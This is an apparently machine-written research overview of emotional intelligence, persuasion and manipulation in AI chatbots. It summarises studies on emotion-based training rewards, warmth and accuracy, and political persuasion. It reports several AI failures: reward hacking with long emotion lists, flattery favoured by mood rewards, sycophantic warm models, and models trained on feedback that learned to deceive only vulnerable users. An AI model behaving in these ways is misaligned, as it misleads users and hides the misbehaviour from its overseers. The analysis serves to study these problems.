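# Persuasion, negotiation and authority in emotionally intelligent AI systems

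## What emotional intelligence, persuasion, negotiation and authority mean in an AI system

Emotionally intelligent AI systems are programs that infer what a person feels from words, voice or face and adjust their replies to match. Most today are chatbots that run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Such a system can use this ability to comfort or teach, but also to change what a person believes, what they pay or whose instructions they follow. Psychologists, philosophers and economists developed the vocabulary for these kinds of influence long before chatbots existed, and most of it applies to AI systems too.

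Suppose a woman's boiler fails in January and she writes to a heating firm's chat assistant. Her messages are short, she asks twice about carbon monoxide, and she mentions a baby. The assistant perceives her emotion and tells her she sounds worried. It then manages that emotion by telling her that she was right to switch the boiler off and that it can't produce carbon monoxide while it is off. Next it negotiates, offering a new boiler for £2,300, down from £2,600, if she books today. When she hesitates, it appeals to the authority of experts by adding that gas engineers advise replacing any boiler over fifteen years old. All of this serves to persuade her to buy. Whether it is good service or a swindle depends on things she cannot see from the chat, such as whether engineers give that advice and whether the discount ends today.

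### Emotional intelligence as four abilities

The psychologists Peter Salovey and John Mayer proposed in 1990 that some people reason better about emotions than others, and in 1997 they sorted this reasoning into four areas. Mayer, Caruso and Salovey (2016), in *The Ability Model of Emotional Intelligence*, restate them with a longer list of skills under each:

- Perceiving emotion: identifying what people feel from face, voice, language and behaviour, up to telling a sincere expression from a false one.
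- Using emotion to help thought: for instance, choosing detailed work when sad and creative work when happy.
- Understanding emotion: knowing what causes a feeling, what follows from it and how it is likely to change, as when anger gives way to satisfaction.
- Managing emotion: keeping up, reducing or intensifying feelings, one's own or another person's, to reach a desired outcome.

Much of emotional intelligence is ordinary inference. Mayer and colleagues give the example of judging whether a friend is sad. His mouth turns down, he moves slowly, he is gloomy about the future, and he has just lost a relationship. Someone who knows that such a loss tends to cause sadness will conclude that he is sad, and can do so without feeling anything. Other skills do seem to require feeling, such as identifying emotions in one's own body or generating an emotion in order to relate to another person's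 experience. An AI system can write sentences that appear to show those skills, but the sentences do not establish that it has feelings. When applied to an AI system, "emotional intelligence" therefore describes performance, and a good score does not settle whether the system experiences anything.

The ability model also suits machines because they can take the same tests as people, and several language models have. Mayer and colleagues hold that researchers should measure emotional intelligence by setting problems and checking the answers against expert judgement or, more controversially, the consensus of test-takers. The rival approach, trait emotional intelligence, relies on people's descriptions of themselves. Mayer and colleagues regard these as invalid measures of ability even in humans, because self-esteem and wishful thinking influence the answers, and a chatbot's account of its own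 empathy is no more trustworthy.

The four areas describe kinds of problem and do not match the abilities that tests identify in people, as Mayer and colleagues concede. Statistical analyses of their own test find between one and three underlying abilities. None finds a separate ability for using emotion in thought, which is also the area that applies least well to a machine.

The model may leave out an ability that matters more for AI. Fradera (2011), in *Influencing others by showing emotion*, describes a theoretical paper by the psychologists Stéphane Côté and Ivona Hideg, who argue that influencing people by displaying emotion is an emotional ability in its own right. A chatbot relies mostly on such displays, and it can write as if glad, hurt or disappointed whether or not any feeling lies behind the words.

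Warmth is a friendly, empathic and sociable style. A developer can produce it with a written instruction (a prompt) or through post-training, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned to predict text. This style does not prove ability, and a warm assistant may misread its user completely. It may also become sycophantic, agreeing with or flattering users rather than being accurate.

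### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Persuasion, broadly defined, is changing what someone believes or does through communication, without force. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed et al., 2024) includes rational persuasion, manipulation and mixtures of the two under this term. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, builds on that scheme. It defines rational persuasion as offering relevant facts and sound reasons, which succeed only if they survive the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses the listener's capacity to reason by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Deception, which means deliberately causing false beliefs, is a special case of manipulation. Coercion is not a form of persuasion, because it forcibly restricts what a person can choose.

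In the boiler case, showing her a photograph of a cracked part would be rational persuasion. Repeatedly bringing up the baby and the gas after the danger has passed would be manipulation, and so would inventing the engineers' rule. It would be coercion if the firm remotely locked her heating until she signed.

Researchers use the word "persuasion" differently. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses it only for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and treats manipulation as separate. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because a change of mind may come from honest arguments, manipulative ones or both. Readers therefore cannot tell from a high score alone whether a system argued honestly or manipulated people.

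A method can be wrong even if its outcome is good. Akbulut and colleagues separate process harm, the wrong done to someone whose reasoning a manipulator subverts, from outcome harm, which occurs only if the attempt works and leaves that person worse off. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that even rational persuasion can cause harm when important information is missing.

Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups the main theories by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. One influential version of the bypassing-reason view defines manipulation as hidden influence. This definition fits subliminal messages and misdirection, but it does not easily cover guilt trips and nagging, which most people would call manipulative even though their targets can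 hardly fail to notice them.

The standard borderline case is a surgeon who thinks an operation is best and so tells the patient that 90% survive it, rather than that 10% die. Some evidence suggests that patients more often choose an operation when they hear the first wording. Reasonable people disagree about whether the surgeon is manipulating the patient. Defenders reply that every statement is true and that the surgeon has to word the figure somehow. The encyclopedia entry responds with the example of Jones, who is bound to bump into other passengers in a crowded subway car, but is not thereby excused for deliberately bumping a rival for a job out of the door. The analogy shows that inevitability alone is no defence, but not that the surgeon has done wrong, because the patient hears nothing false and, unlike the rival, loses no option.

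One of the tactics listed in the same entry suggests a workable test for emotional appeals, which is whether the manipulator induces a feeling that makes a choice "seem more appropriate than it really is". An assistant that makes a customer afraid of a boiler that leaks gas may be doing the customer a service, because the fear fits the facts. The fear would not fit the facts if the boiler were sound.

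Many definitions also require that the manipulator act deliberately, and it is unclear what that means for a language model. Akbulut and colleagues do not need to settle this, because they count manipulative cues in what the model writes. They do so once when its instructions tell it to use such cues and once when the instructions give it only a covert goal. Intention in the ordinary sense can then be attributed to whoever wrote the instructions.

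### Formal and epistemic authority

People also change course because of who is speaking. Formal authority is the power to instruct that comes with a role. Shane Saunderson, whose experiment on obedience to a robot was described by University of Toronto Engineering, gives bosses, teachers and parents as examples. He distinguishes it from "real" authority, which is control over decisions such as rewards and punishments. Someone has epistemic authority when others believe them because they seem to know better. A warehouse worker may follow a scheduling system's orders while thinking they are stupid, because the employer has put the system in charge of shifts. A patient may accept a chatbot's interpretation of a blood test even though the chatbot has no power over her.

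The heating assistant has no formal authority over its customer. It relies on the epistemic authority of gas engineers, and if she accepts the rule on trust, she is showing deference, which means adopting an AI system's judgement in place of her own. Deference is often sensible, since nobody can check everything. But unlike rational persuasion, it doesn't involve examining the reasons, so its soundness depends on whether the source really does know better. Manipulation can also produce deference. One tactic on the encyclopedia's list, commonly called gaslighting, is to make a person doubt her own judgement so that she will rely on the manipulator's advice.

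### Bargaining

A reservation price is the worst price a party will accept before walking away. Say the boiler and its fitting cost the firm £1,900, so it will not sell for less, and the customer has a competitor's quote of £2,500 for the same job, so she will not pay more. Any price within this bargaining range leaves both better off than no deal, and their combined gain is £600. At £2,300 the firm gains £400 and she gains £200. Bargaining over the price divides a fixed gain, because each further pound off the price moves a pound from the firm to her.

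The two sides can also enlarge the joint gain. Suppose a service plan is worth £200 to her and costs the firm £80 to provide. Including it raises the joint gain by £120 to £720. At a price of £2,420 with the plan, she gains £280 and the firm gains £440, so both do better than before even though the price is higher. Finding such a trade depends on learning what the other side values, which gives an advantage to a negotiator who understands people.

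Emotional skill also affects the division. If the customer shows signs of panic, the firm can infer that she may not wait for another quote. Influence can also change her reservation price. If the assistant frightens her until she would pay £2,800, the bargaining range grows by £300 on paper, but the boiler is worth no more to her than before. The same arithmetic applies when she has an AI agent bargain for her. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and can take actions, such as making offers. Her agent needs to know her limit and keep it from the firm.

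### What people do with emotional skill

Popular writing in the 1990s tended to equate emotional intelligence with good character. Côté, DeCelles and colleagues (2011) tested this idea in *The Jekyll and Hyde of Emotional Intelligence* by measuring how well people knew which ways of regulating emotion work. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde*, participants in the first of two studies reported how central kindness and compassion were to their sense of self, then chose how many points to take from a common pool. Taking more points improved their chance in a lottery, but there would be no lottery if everyone took the maximum. People with a strong moral identity treated the group better, and the link was stronger among those who knew more about regulating emotion.

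The second study looked at Machiavellianism, a readiness to use and deceive others for one's own ends. Participants were asked whether they had done things such as publicly embarrassing someone at work, so the results depend on what they were willing to admit. More Machiavellian participants reported treating colleagues worse, and knowledge of emotion regulation again strengthened the link. "Emotional intelligence is not character," Côté said. *Does Emotional Intelligence have a "Dark" Side?*, a review by Davis and Nichols (2016), gives the sample size as 252. The review is inconsistent about the effect of skill alone. Its table links skill to less mistreatment, while its text reports no direct link, but neither links skill alone to more mistreatment.

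*Strategic use of emotional intelligence in organizational settings* (Kilduff, Chiaburu and Menges, 2010) proposes, but does not test, four ways an emotionally skilled person might exploit others: watching the emotions of people who matter, disguising or displaying their own emotions for gain, stirring up feelings and letting people mistake the cause, and controlling the flow of emotionally charged news. Government Executive's *The Dark Side of Emotional Intelligence* (2014) gives an example from a computer company, where a manager told a colleague how excited everyone was about the colleague's project while quietly moving his own organisation away from it, so that the colleague would take the blame when it failed.

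The link between emotional skill and manipulation is easy to overstate. *The Relationship between Emotional Intelligence and the Dark Triad Personality Traits* (2019), which pools many studies, reports a correlation of −0.29 between emotional intelligence and Machiavellianism, so more Machiavellian people are on average somewhat less emotionally skilled. A literature review, *Inter- and Intrapersonal Downsides of Accurately Perceiving Others' Emotions*, found little evidence that people who read emotions well use the skill to hurt others. Davis and Nichols collected 34 studies of harmful effects, but they searched for words such as "harmful" and kept only statistically significant results, so their collection cannot show how common such effects are. A recurring finding is that manipulation goes with the combination of emotional skill and dark traits. In *The Dark Side of Emotion Recognition*,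 which compared Germany and China, people reported the most manipulative tactics when they both read emotions well and scored high on dark traits, though the pattern varied by gender and country.

In people, then, emotional skill seems to amplify existing aims. An AI system's instructions and training history can direct its behavior as motives direct a person's. This is an analogy that research on office workers cannot confirm, but one result is consistent with it. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, reports that the models in Google DeepMind's tests were most manipulative when researchers explicitly told them to be.

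### Reading a persuasion experiment

Researchers measure how much an AI system influences people by assigning participants to groups at random. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants to rate a belief on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the topic with the model for at least five exchanges, while a control group turned over static information cards, and everyone gave a final rating. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so a final difference too large to be explained by chance can be attributed to the treatment.

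If the treated group averages 58 and the control group 50, the effect is 58 − 50 = 8 points. This doesn't show what percentage of people changed their minds, because the average is the same whether everyone moved 8 points or a fifth of the group moved 40 and the rest stayed put. Comparing the treated group only with its own earlier answers is also misleading. If both groups began at 46, the treated group rose by 12 points, but 4 of those would have come without the conversation.

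What the 8 points measure depends on the control group. In the DeepMind study, the cards also favoured one side, so the comparison measures what conversation adds to one-sided reading. If a third group had read nothing and averaged 45, the effect of the conversation compared with no information would be 13 points.

Sample size also affects how precisely a study can estimate an effect. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, which is plausible on such a scale, the 95% confidence interval around an effect of 8 points runs from about 1 to 15 with 100 people in each group, and from about 6 to 10 with 1,000 in each. Simon puts the average effect in a large British study of political conversations with AI at around 10 points. Because a shift on a scale is not an action, Akbulut and colleagues also asked participants for commitments, including one that involved money.

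To test whether emotional skill makes an AI system more persuasive, an experiment needs the same model to argue the same case warmly to one group and plainly to another. If the average opinion score is 58 after the warm version, 57 after the plain one and 50 in the control group, the warm version moved opinion by 8 points, and its warmth accounts for 1 of them.

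## How AI systems read emotion and are trained to respond to it

Large language models outscore the average person on written tests of emotional intelligence, but these tests only measure whether a model can pick a good response from a list. Comforting someone over a whole conversation is harder, and some developers now train for it by rewarding a model when a simulated person's mood improves. But mood can improve because the model helped or because it flattered the person, and a reward based only on mood is the same either way.

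### Written tests

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five standard tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. The models averaged 81% correct, compared with 56% for humans. The human average comes from the studies that first validated each test, not from a new sample.

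The University of Geneva press release *Could AI understand emotions better than we do?* includes a sample test question in which a colleague has stolen Michael's idea and is unfairly receiving congratulations for it. The options for Michael's most effective reaction are to argue with the colleague, talk to his superior, silently resent the colleague or steal an idea back. The correct answer is to talk to his superior.

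This test item leaves out much of what makes such situations hard in life. In a real conversation Michael might say only that the meeting went "great", and a listener would have to notice the sarcasm, find out what happened and work out whether he wants advice at all. Nobody would supply four options, most of them plainly bad. His next message would also depend on the first reply, so an early mistake could spoil the rest. The right answer is also ordinary workplace advice, and language models have processed a great deal of it, possibly including some of the published test items. A high score is good evidence that a model knows what experts recommend once someone has described the situation in words, but it is little evidence of whether the model would have recognised the situation by itself.

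ChatGPT-4 also wrote new items for all five tests, and 467 people in five studies took both the original and new versions. A statistical test of equivalence showed that the two were equally difficult. It did not establish equivalence in clarity, realism, variety of content or internal consistency, though every difference was small (under a quarter of a standard deviation). People's scores on the two versions correlated at 0.46. The press release's claim that the new tests were as reliable, clear and realistic as the originals slightly overstates these results.

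### Reading emotion in dialogue and on video

A system that answers people live has to identify the emotion first. The simplest way is to choose from a fixed list. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces LUSTER, a booking assistant that does this for every user message. The model scores seven labels (neutral, fearful, dissatisfied, apologetic, abusive, excited, satisfied) and takes the highest. It then identifies the user's request, searches a database, selects an action, picks one of five manners, such as compassionate or enthusiastic, and then writes its reply. The emotion label is part of the input to each later step, so a wrong label can affect the search as well as the tone.

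Seven labels are a crude way to describe emotion, so Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AffectGPT-RL*, let the model name emotions in its own words after processing a video of someone speaking. These answers are harder to score because words with similar meanings, such as "happy" and "joyful", should count as the same answer, while words that only share some letters, such as "joyful" and "awful", should not. The researchers score answers using emotion wheels, which are charts that group related emotion words. Standard training cannot optimise this score directly, so they used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and a reward makes the better ones more likely.

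The model began to answer with long lists of emotions, because scoring with the emotion wheel did not penalize synonyms and every extra word was another chance of a match. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not want. A length penalty corrected it. If human annotators gave two emotion words and the model gives eight, one version of the penalty multiplies the reward by 2/8. With that penalty, the lists shrank and the score fell only from 68.39 to 67.79, so the extra words had added very little and most of the score reflected emotion recognition.

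Video tests like this one cover perception, which the written tests skip, but they also have limits. Each clip contains a single utterance, the model doesn't have to reply to anyone, and the correct answer is the emotion annotators saw in the speaker, which may not be the one the speaker felt.

Researchers usually test replies over a whole dialogue by having a second language model play the human. On one such test from 2025, the leading models differed far more than multiple-choice scores might suggest. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 82.4 out of 100, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 62.7. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, scored 13.3. Researchers used Qwen2.5-7B in an experiment on teaching emotional skill.

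### Rewarding a simulated user's mood

Developers usually make a chatbot agreeable by having people compare pairs of replies and training the model towards the ones they prefer. *Artificial Emotion*, a survey by Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), points out a weakness of this method. The model learns which comforting phrases annotators rate highly, but not whether the comfort helped anyone, because annotators don't see what happened after the reply.

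Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, a team at Tencent, replaced the annotators with a simulated user who stays until the end. One round of training goes like this:

1. A large language model, DeepSeek-V3, receives a part to play. It consists of a persona, a background story, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention, such as wanting praise or wanting a critical analysis of what went wrong.
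2. The model in training writes a reply to the user's opening message. In the more successful version it first writes out its reasoning, which the user does not see.
3. The simulator reasons about how this person would take this reply, moves an emotion score between 0 and 100 up or down, and writes the user's next message to fit the new mood.
4. The exchange continues until the user's emotional goal is met, the turns run out or the score drops to zero.
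5. The final score, divided by 100, is the reward for the whole conversation. A user who ends at 70 yields 0.70.
6. A learning algorithm adjusts the model so that replies like those in the well-rewarded conversations become more likely. The team compared two algorithms: PPO, which limits how far one update can change the model, and GRPO, which runs several conversations from the same start (four here) and compares their rewards.

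Wang and colleagues call the emotion score "verifiable" because it follows from reasoning steps that anyone can read. The word normally applies to rewards in mathematics, where a program checks the answer against the correct one. The emotion score has no true value to check against, because it is a language model's rating of how an imaginary person feels. The team does cite evidence that such scores correlate with established psychological measures of empathy.

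Training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 13.3 to 79.2, close to that of the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of conversations that ended at the top of the emotional scale rose from 2% to 42%, and the share that ended below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. In casual chat, which was not part of the training scenarios, the score rose from 37.8 to 62.1. Most other skills changed little. Mathematics fell from 77.8 to 76.6 and instruction-following from 70.4 to 68.6, while coding improved slightly. When the model was trained the same way but without writing out its reasoning first, it scored only 61.7.

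However, DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing, and the commercial models in the comparison had no such training. A model that had only learned what pleases DeepSeek-V3 would do as well on these tests as one that had learned to comfort people. Tests with human users would show which the model had learned, but the published gains come from simulated users.

The team also found that the trained models used praise and "deep empathy" much more often than before, while advice stayed rare. Wang and colleagues describe this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy. But their category of deep empathy includes agreeing with the user's view, and the users' hidden intentions lead the reward to favour agreement in some scenarios. In about a quarter of the 500 training scenarios, the user either believes he or she did nothing wrong and wants to hear so (66 scenarios) or wants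 praise for specific actions (57). In roughly another quarter, the user wants help with self-reflection or a critical look at the underlying problems, so the reward does not always favour flattery. When it does, the reward does not depend on whether the user was at fault.

Making the simulated user harder to please led to worse models. The stricter user hid its intentions and responded well to only 33% of strategies, compared with 52% for the original. Even when tested with the stricter user, models trained with it scored lower than models trained with the original (44.7 compared with 59.6, among models that reasoned first). Wang and colleagues think that strict users gave a weak model too little feedback to learn from. They also say the easier user may respond well to general encouragement that misses the point of the conversation. The easier user therefore works better for training with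 this method, but is also more likely to teach a model that encouragement is enough.

The same loop would train persuasion if the simulator scored agreement with a claim instead of mood.

### When flattery wins

Feng and colleagues use a different emotional reward. From the same point in a conversation, LUSTER writes several alternative replies. A simulated user reacts to each, and the reaction counts as +1 if positive, 0 if neutral and −1 if negative. The program then compares the alternatives with each other:

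$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{average reward of the alternatives}}{\text{standard deviation of those rewards}}$$

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A relative reward is useful because some users, such as a customer whose train has been cancelled, will be annoyed after almost any reply. A reward for absolute mood would discourage even the best reply, whereas a relative reward credits the one that leaves the customer least annoyed. RLVER's GRPO variant makes a similar comparison, but it uses the user's mood at the end of each conversation, while Feng and colleagues use the user's next message.

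An invented case shows how such a comparison can discourage honesty. Daniel, a simulated user, is upset because his manager criticised him in front of the team for a late report. He had agreed to the deadline and forgotten it, but he wants to hear that he was not at fault. One reply tells him that being criticised in public is humiliating, but that he was still responsible for missing the deadline. It leaves him at 55 on the emotion scale. The other reply tells him that he did nothing wrong and that his manager is a bully, and it leaves him at 80.

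The average is 67.5 and each score lies 12.5 points from it, so the standard deviation is 12.5. The honest reply's advantage is (55 − 67.5) / 12.5 = −1 and the flattering reply's is (80 − 67.5) / 12.5 = +1, so training makes the flattering reply more likely. With only two alternatives, the size of the gap makes no difference either. If the honest reply had left Daniel at 79, the advantages would still be −1 and +1, so a barely noticeable preference for flattery would change the model as much as a strong one. This effect is weaker with more alternatives, but it doesn't disappear.

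Now suppose a fact-checking program adds 30 points to any accurate reply. The honest reply rises to 85 while the flattering one stays at 80, so their advantages swap. With a bonus of only 20, the flattering reply would still score higher. If the designers instead convert mood and accuracy into advantages separately and then add them, the honest reply comes out ahead only if accuracy carries more weight than mood. Either way, the reward for accuracy has to exceed whatever a falsehood gains by improving the user's mood.

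Something similar happened in LUSTER, but with completed bookings instead of honesty. Feng and colleagues trained the same assistant with different rewards and ran 3,000 simulated conversations with each version. User sentiment ranges from −1 to +1, and the last column shows the share of details that the assistant left out or made up.

| Training | Tasks completed | User sentiment | Detail errors |
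|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human operators only | 54.4% | 0.327 | 1.69% |
| Imitation, with emotion labels | 54.7% | 0.342 | 1.50% |
| Labels plus reward for sentiment | 49.0% | 0.404 | 2.19% |
| Labels plus reward for task success | 56.9% | 0.339 | 1.89% |
| Labels plus both rewards | 58.0% | 0.352 | 1.71% |

Rewarding sentiment alone produced the happiest simulated users but the fewest completed bookings. Feng and colleagues suggest that the assistant could please the simulator even when its reply contained invented or incomplete information. Adding the reward for success reversed the drop in completed bookings and kept some of the improvement in sentiment. When the team repeated the experiment with another base model, Phi-3.5-mini, the sentiment reward instead raised task completion from 47.5% to 49.8%, though detail errors still increased.

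### Training on appraisals

According to appraisal theory, emotions come from how people interpret events in light of their goals and their ability to cope. Someone who loses a job may be angry if they see the loss as unjust, or afraid if they see no way to pay the rent. In *EmoLLM*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) train a model to work through such interpretations before it replies.

The model fills in five items in a fixed order. It starts with the facts of the situation and the person's needs, uses them to infer the person's appraisal of the situation, and infers the emotion from that appraisal. It then uses all four to choose a strategy. For Daniel, the facts would include the forgotten deadline, and the need might be his colleagues' respect. His appraisal is that the manager shamed him and that he can't undo it, and his emotion is a mixture of shame and anger. A good strategy would be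 to acknowledge the humiliation and help him plan a talk with the manager. This order makes the model consider the deadline from the start, which it would have little reason to do if it went straight from "angry" to "soothe him".

Training has two stages. The model first learns the format from dialogues with added knowledge about emotions and from examples written by a stronger model. It then practises on simulated users. After each practice reply, the model takes the user's perspective and predicts how the reply would change the user's needs, appraisal and emotion. A language model scores the plausibility of the predicted change, factual reliability and the quality of the reasoning, and deducts points for elaborate reasoning about simple questions. A further reward is based on how the user's emotions change over the whole conversation.

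Of these rewards, factual reliability is the main defence against flattery. Plausibility would not protect Daniel, because it is plausible that flattery would make him feel better. Looking further ahead might protect him, since a model that predicted several steps could predict that he would confront his manager and come off worse. Zhang and colleagues prove that longer lookahead reduces the error from ignoring later consequences, with a bound that shrinks by a constant factor for each step. But the bound is loose: if each step counts for 90% of the one before and rewards never exceed 1, it falls only from 9 with one step to 5.9 with five. Predictions about an imagined person also become less reliable the further ahead they go, so the team keeps the lookahead short.

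Zhang and colleagues tested EmoLLM in four kinds of conversation and compared it with an RLVER-style method on the same base model. In emotional support, where the untrained model already succeeded in 88.7% of conversations, EmoLLM reached 92.1% and the RLVER method 91.1%. The gap was widest in discussions of academic peer review, at 96.2% against 86.6%. EmoLLM's empathy was also rated more fitting in all four settings. Because EmoLLM's reward also covers factual reliability and RLVER's does not, these results support the method as a whole but don't show how much the appraisals contributed. The tests also relied on role-play with simulated users, as RLVER's did.

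### What models learn from user approval

Developers can cheaply collect approval from real users, for instance through thumbs-up buttons, and use it as a training reward. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users in settings that resembled practical use. The models reliably learned extreme tactics, including manipulation and deception. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify those users and use the tactics on them, while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

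That second result makes the problem difficult to catch. If 2% of users are vulnerable, an inspector who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance (0.98^50) of seeing none in which the model misbehaves. The average rating would also look excellent. The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce bad behaviour when some users reward it, but it doesn't show how often deployed chatbots behave this way, because the researchers chose how many simulated users were vulnerable and how those users responded.

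### Training a model to be warm

A model may also become less accurate even if its training doesn't reward approval. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) changed only the style of the training examples. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's answers to be warmer, with instructions to keep the meaning and the facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten answers, training them to produce similar text. The models ranged from Llama-8b, with 8 billion parameters, to GPT-4o.

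The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of questions, with error rates rising by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The abstract reports an increase of 10 to 30 points, but the average in the results is 7.43 after allowing for differences between models and tasks. That is still a large increase for models whose original error rates ranged from 4% to 35%.

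The Oxford Internet Institute (2026), in a web summary with the same title, gives the example of asking a model whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models answer that this is a hoax, but a warm model might call coughing "an interesting response" and discuss it with fascination.

What users revealed about themselves affected the size of the gap between warm and original models:

- With no personal information in the question, the warm models made 7.43 points more errors.
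- When the user expressed sadness, the difference grew to 11.9 points.
- When the user showed admiration for or deference to the model, it shrank to 5.24 points.
- When the user stated a wrong belief, it was 11 points, and when a wrong belief came with an emotion, 12.1.

The original models also made more errors when users stated wrong beliefs, so warmth training worsened existing sycophancy. Among the personal contexts, sadness had the largest effect, which is awkward because developers make chatbots warm partly for people in distress.

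Ibrahim and colleagues then looked for other explanations. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on knowledge, and they refused harmful requests about as often. They wrote shorter answers, but controlling for length reduced the effect only to 6.99 points. In the most telling check, three models were trained on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. These models kept their accuracy or improved, apart from increases in error of up to 3 points. Instructing a model to be warm, without training, also reduced accuracy, but by less and not consistently.

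The questions in this study all had clear right answers and combined personal disclosure with a factual query, a combination that may be rare in ordinary use. Commercial developers also use more elaborate training than the study did. But something similar has happened in a commercial product. Ibrahim and colleagues note that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o's personality over concerns about sycophancy.

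### Whether warmth is to blame

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning on old chat logs, whatever their tone, makes a model worse at the skills that the tests measure. They collected 15,870 conversations from the same public source, about ten times as many as Ibrahim and colleagues used. They trained copies of three models on the chatbot's original answers and other copies on warm rewrites.

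Training on the original answers also lowered scores, which suggests that warmth was not the only cause. On the test of common misconceptions, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.74 to 0.65 with either version, while Qwen3-8B lost 0.09 with the original answers and 0.06 with the warm ones. In mathematics, Llama lost 0.14 with the original answers and gained 0.02 with the warm ones.

This conflicts with the cold-style check in the *Nature* study, where training on cold versions of the same conversations did little harm. Several differences could explain the conflict. GPT-4o wrote the cold answers and may have improved on the originals. The check also covered only larger models, and small ones seem to lose general skills more easily during fine-tuning, as Llama-8b did. Neither team ran the other's control on the other's models, so the question remains open.

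Some of the results in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat* count against its title. In a second experiment, the team trained on 4,803 examples drawn from tasks similar to those in the tests, which removes most of the mismatch the team blames. Most scores then held steady under warm training, but honesty fell. One test checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states as its belief. On that test, Llama fell from 0.50 to 0.27, Qwen from 0.31 to 0.22 and DeepSeek-R1 from 0.68 to 0.55. The test has only 125 questions, so Qwen's drop could be chance, but Llama's is far too large. For all three models, versions that matched the tone to the task scored higher than the warm ones. The experiment had no version with unchanged tone, which would have shown how much of the loss came from warmth.

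The sycophancy results don't rule out harm from warmth either. Before any training, the three models resisted the user's view in only 4% to 6% of test items, so their scores had little room to fall. The eleven standard tests also don't reproduce the situation in which Ibrahim and colleagues found the greatest harm, where an upset user asks a factual question and states a wrong answer. Shi and colleagues built a separate set of questions, EmoFact, to examine emotional framing.

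Current evidence suggests that fine-tuning on chat logs can make a small model less accurate, whatever the tone. Uniform warmth probably reduces accuracy further, most of all when the user is wrong.

### Keeping the warmth and the accuracy

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two ways to make a warm model more accurate. One is to reward warmth and accuracy together, which resembles what LUSTER did with mood and bookings. The other is to train on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. They have not tested either, and they leave open whether such methods can preserve both warmth and accuracy.

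Shi and colleagues tested a remedy in which the model's tone varies with the subject. Their training examples were direct for mathematics, logic and law, firm where a user pressed a mistaken or one-sided view, professional for medicine and safety, and warm only for emotional support, which made up 17% of the total. With Llama, the share of answers that resisted the user's view rose from 3.7% to 9.6%, and safety scores improved by 0.08. However, the model still went along with the user about nine times out of ten, and its coding score dropped by 0.11. The gains may be smaller on other tasks, because the training examples came from tasks like those in the tests.

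Instructions alone achieve less. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every answer, its trivia score fell from 0.732 to 0.620. Telling it to be warm about feelings and direct about facts avoided that drop and gave the best trivia score of the eight instructions they tried, but none of the eight brought its rate of sycophantic answers below 89%.

Another approach looks at the model's internal activity. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats warmth and compliance with harmful requests as two directions in the numbers a model computes as it processes text. If the directions point partly the same way, pushing a model towards warmth also pushes it towards compliance, in proportion to the cosine of the angle between them. With a cosine of 0.5, for example, half of the push carries over. Fine-tuning with disagreeable personas reduced the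 cosine in all four models, by a large amount in Llama-3.1-8B and modestly in the Mistral and Qwen models, where it was already low. The models became safer, and their replies measured warmer than before, so a colder tone can't explain the improvement. General knowledge declined modestly. Safety here means refusing harmful requests, which warmth training did not affect in the *Nature* study. The result therefore does not yet show that the method would stop a warm model from agreeing with a sad user's mistake.

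## How persuasive AI conversation is and why

In experiments, a ten-minute conversation with a language model shifts political opinions by around 10 points on a 100-point scale. When both sides have to type, the best models shift opinions further than champion debaters do. Much of this advantage seems to come from models' ability to fit far more factual claims into a conversation than a person can. Most of the change in opinion fades within a year, though, and the evidence comes mainly from paid participants.

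### Training and prompting a model to persuade

RLVER trained a model on the moods of simulated users, and a similar method also works for changing the opinions of real people. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 adults in the UK and 707 political issues. As in the Google DeepMind study, participants rated a political statement before and after the chat. The researchers instructed the model to argue for one side. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

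Across all the conditions, opinion shifted an average of 9.4 points more than in a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Conversation also worked better than a written argument. GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 6.9 points with a 200-word message and by about 10.5 in a chat. A smaller study by Argyle and colleagues, also from 2025, had not found this advantage.

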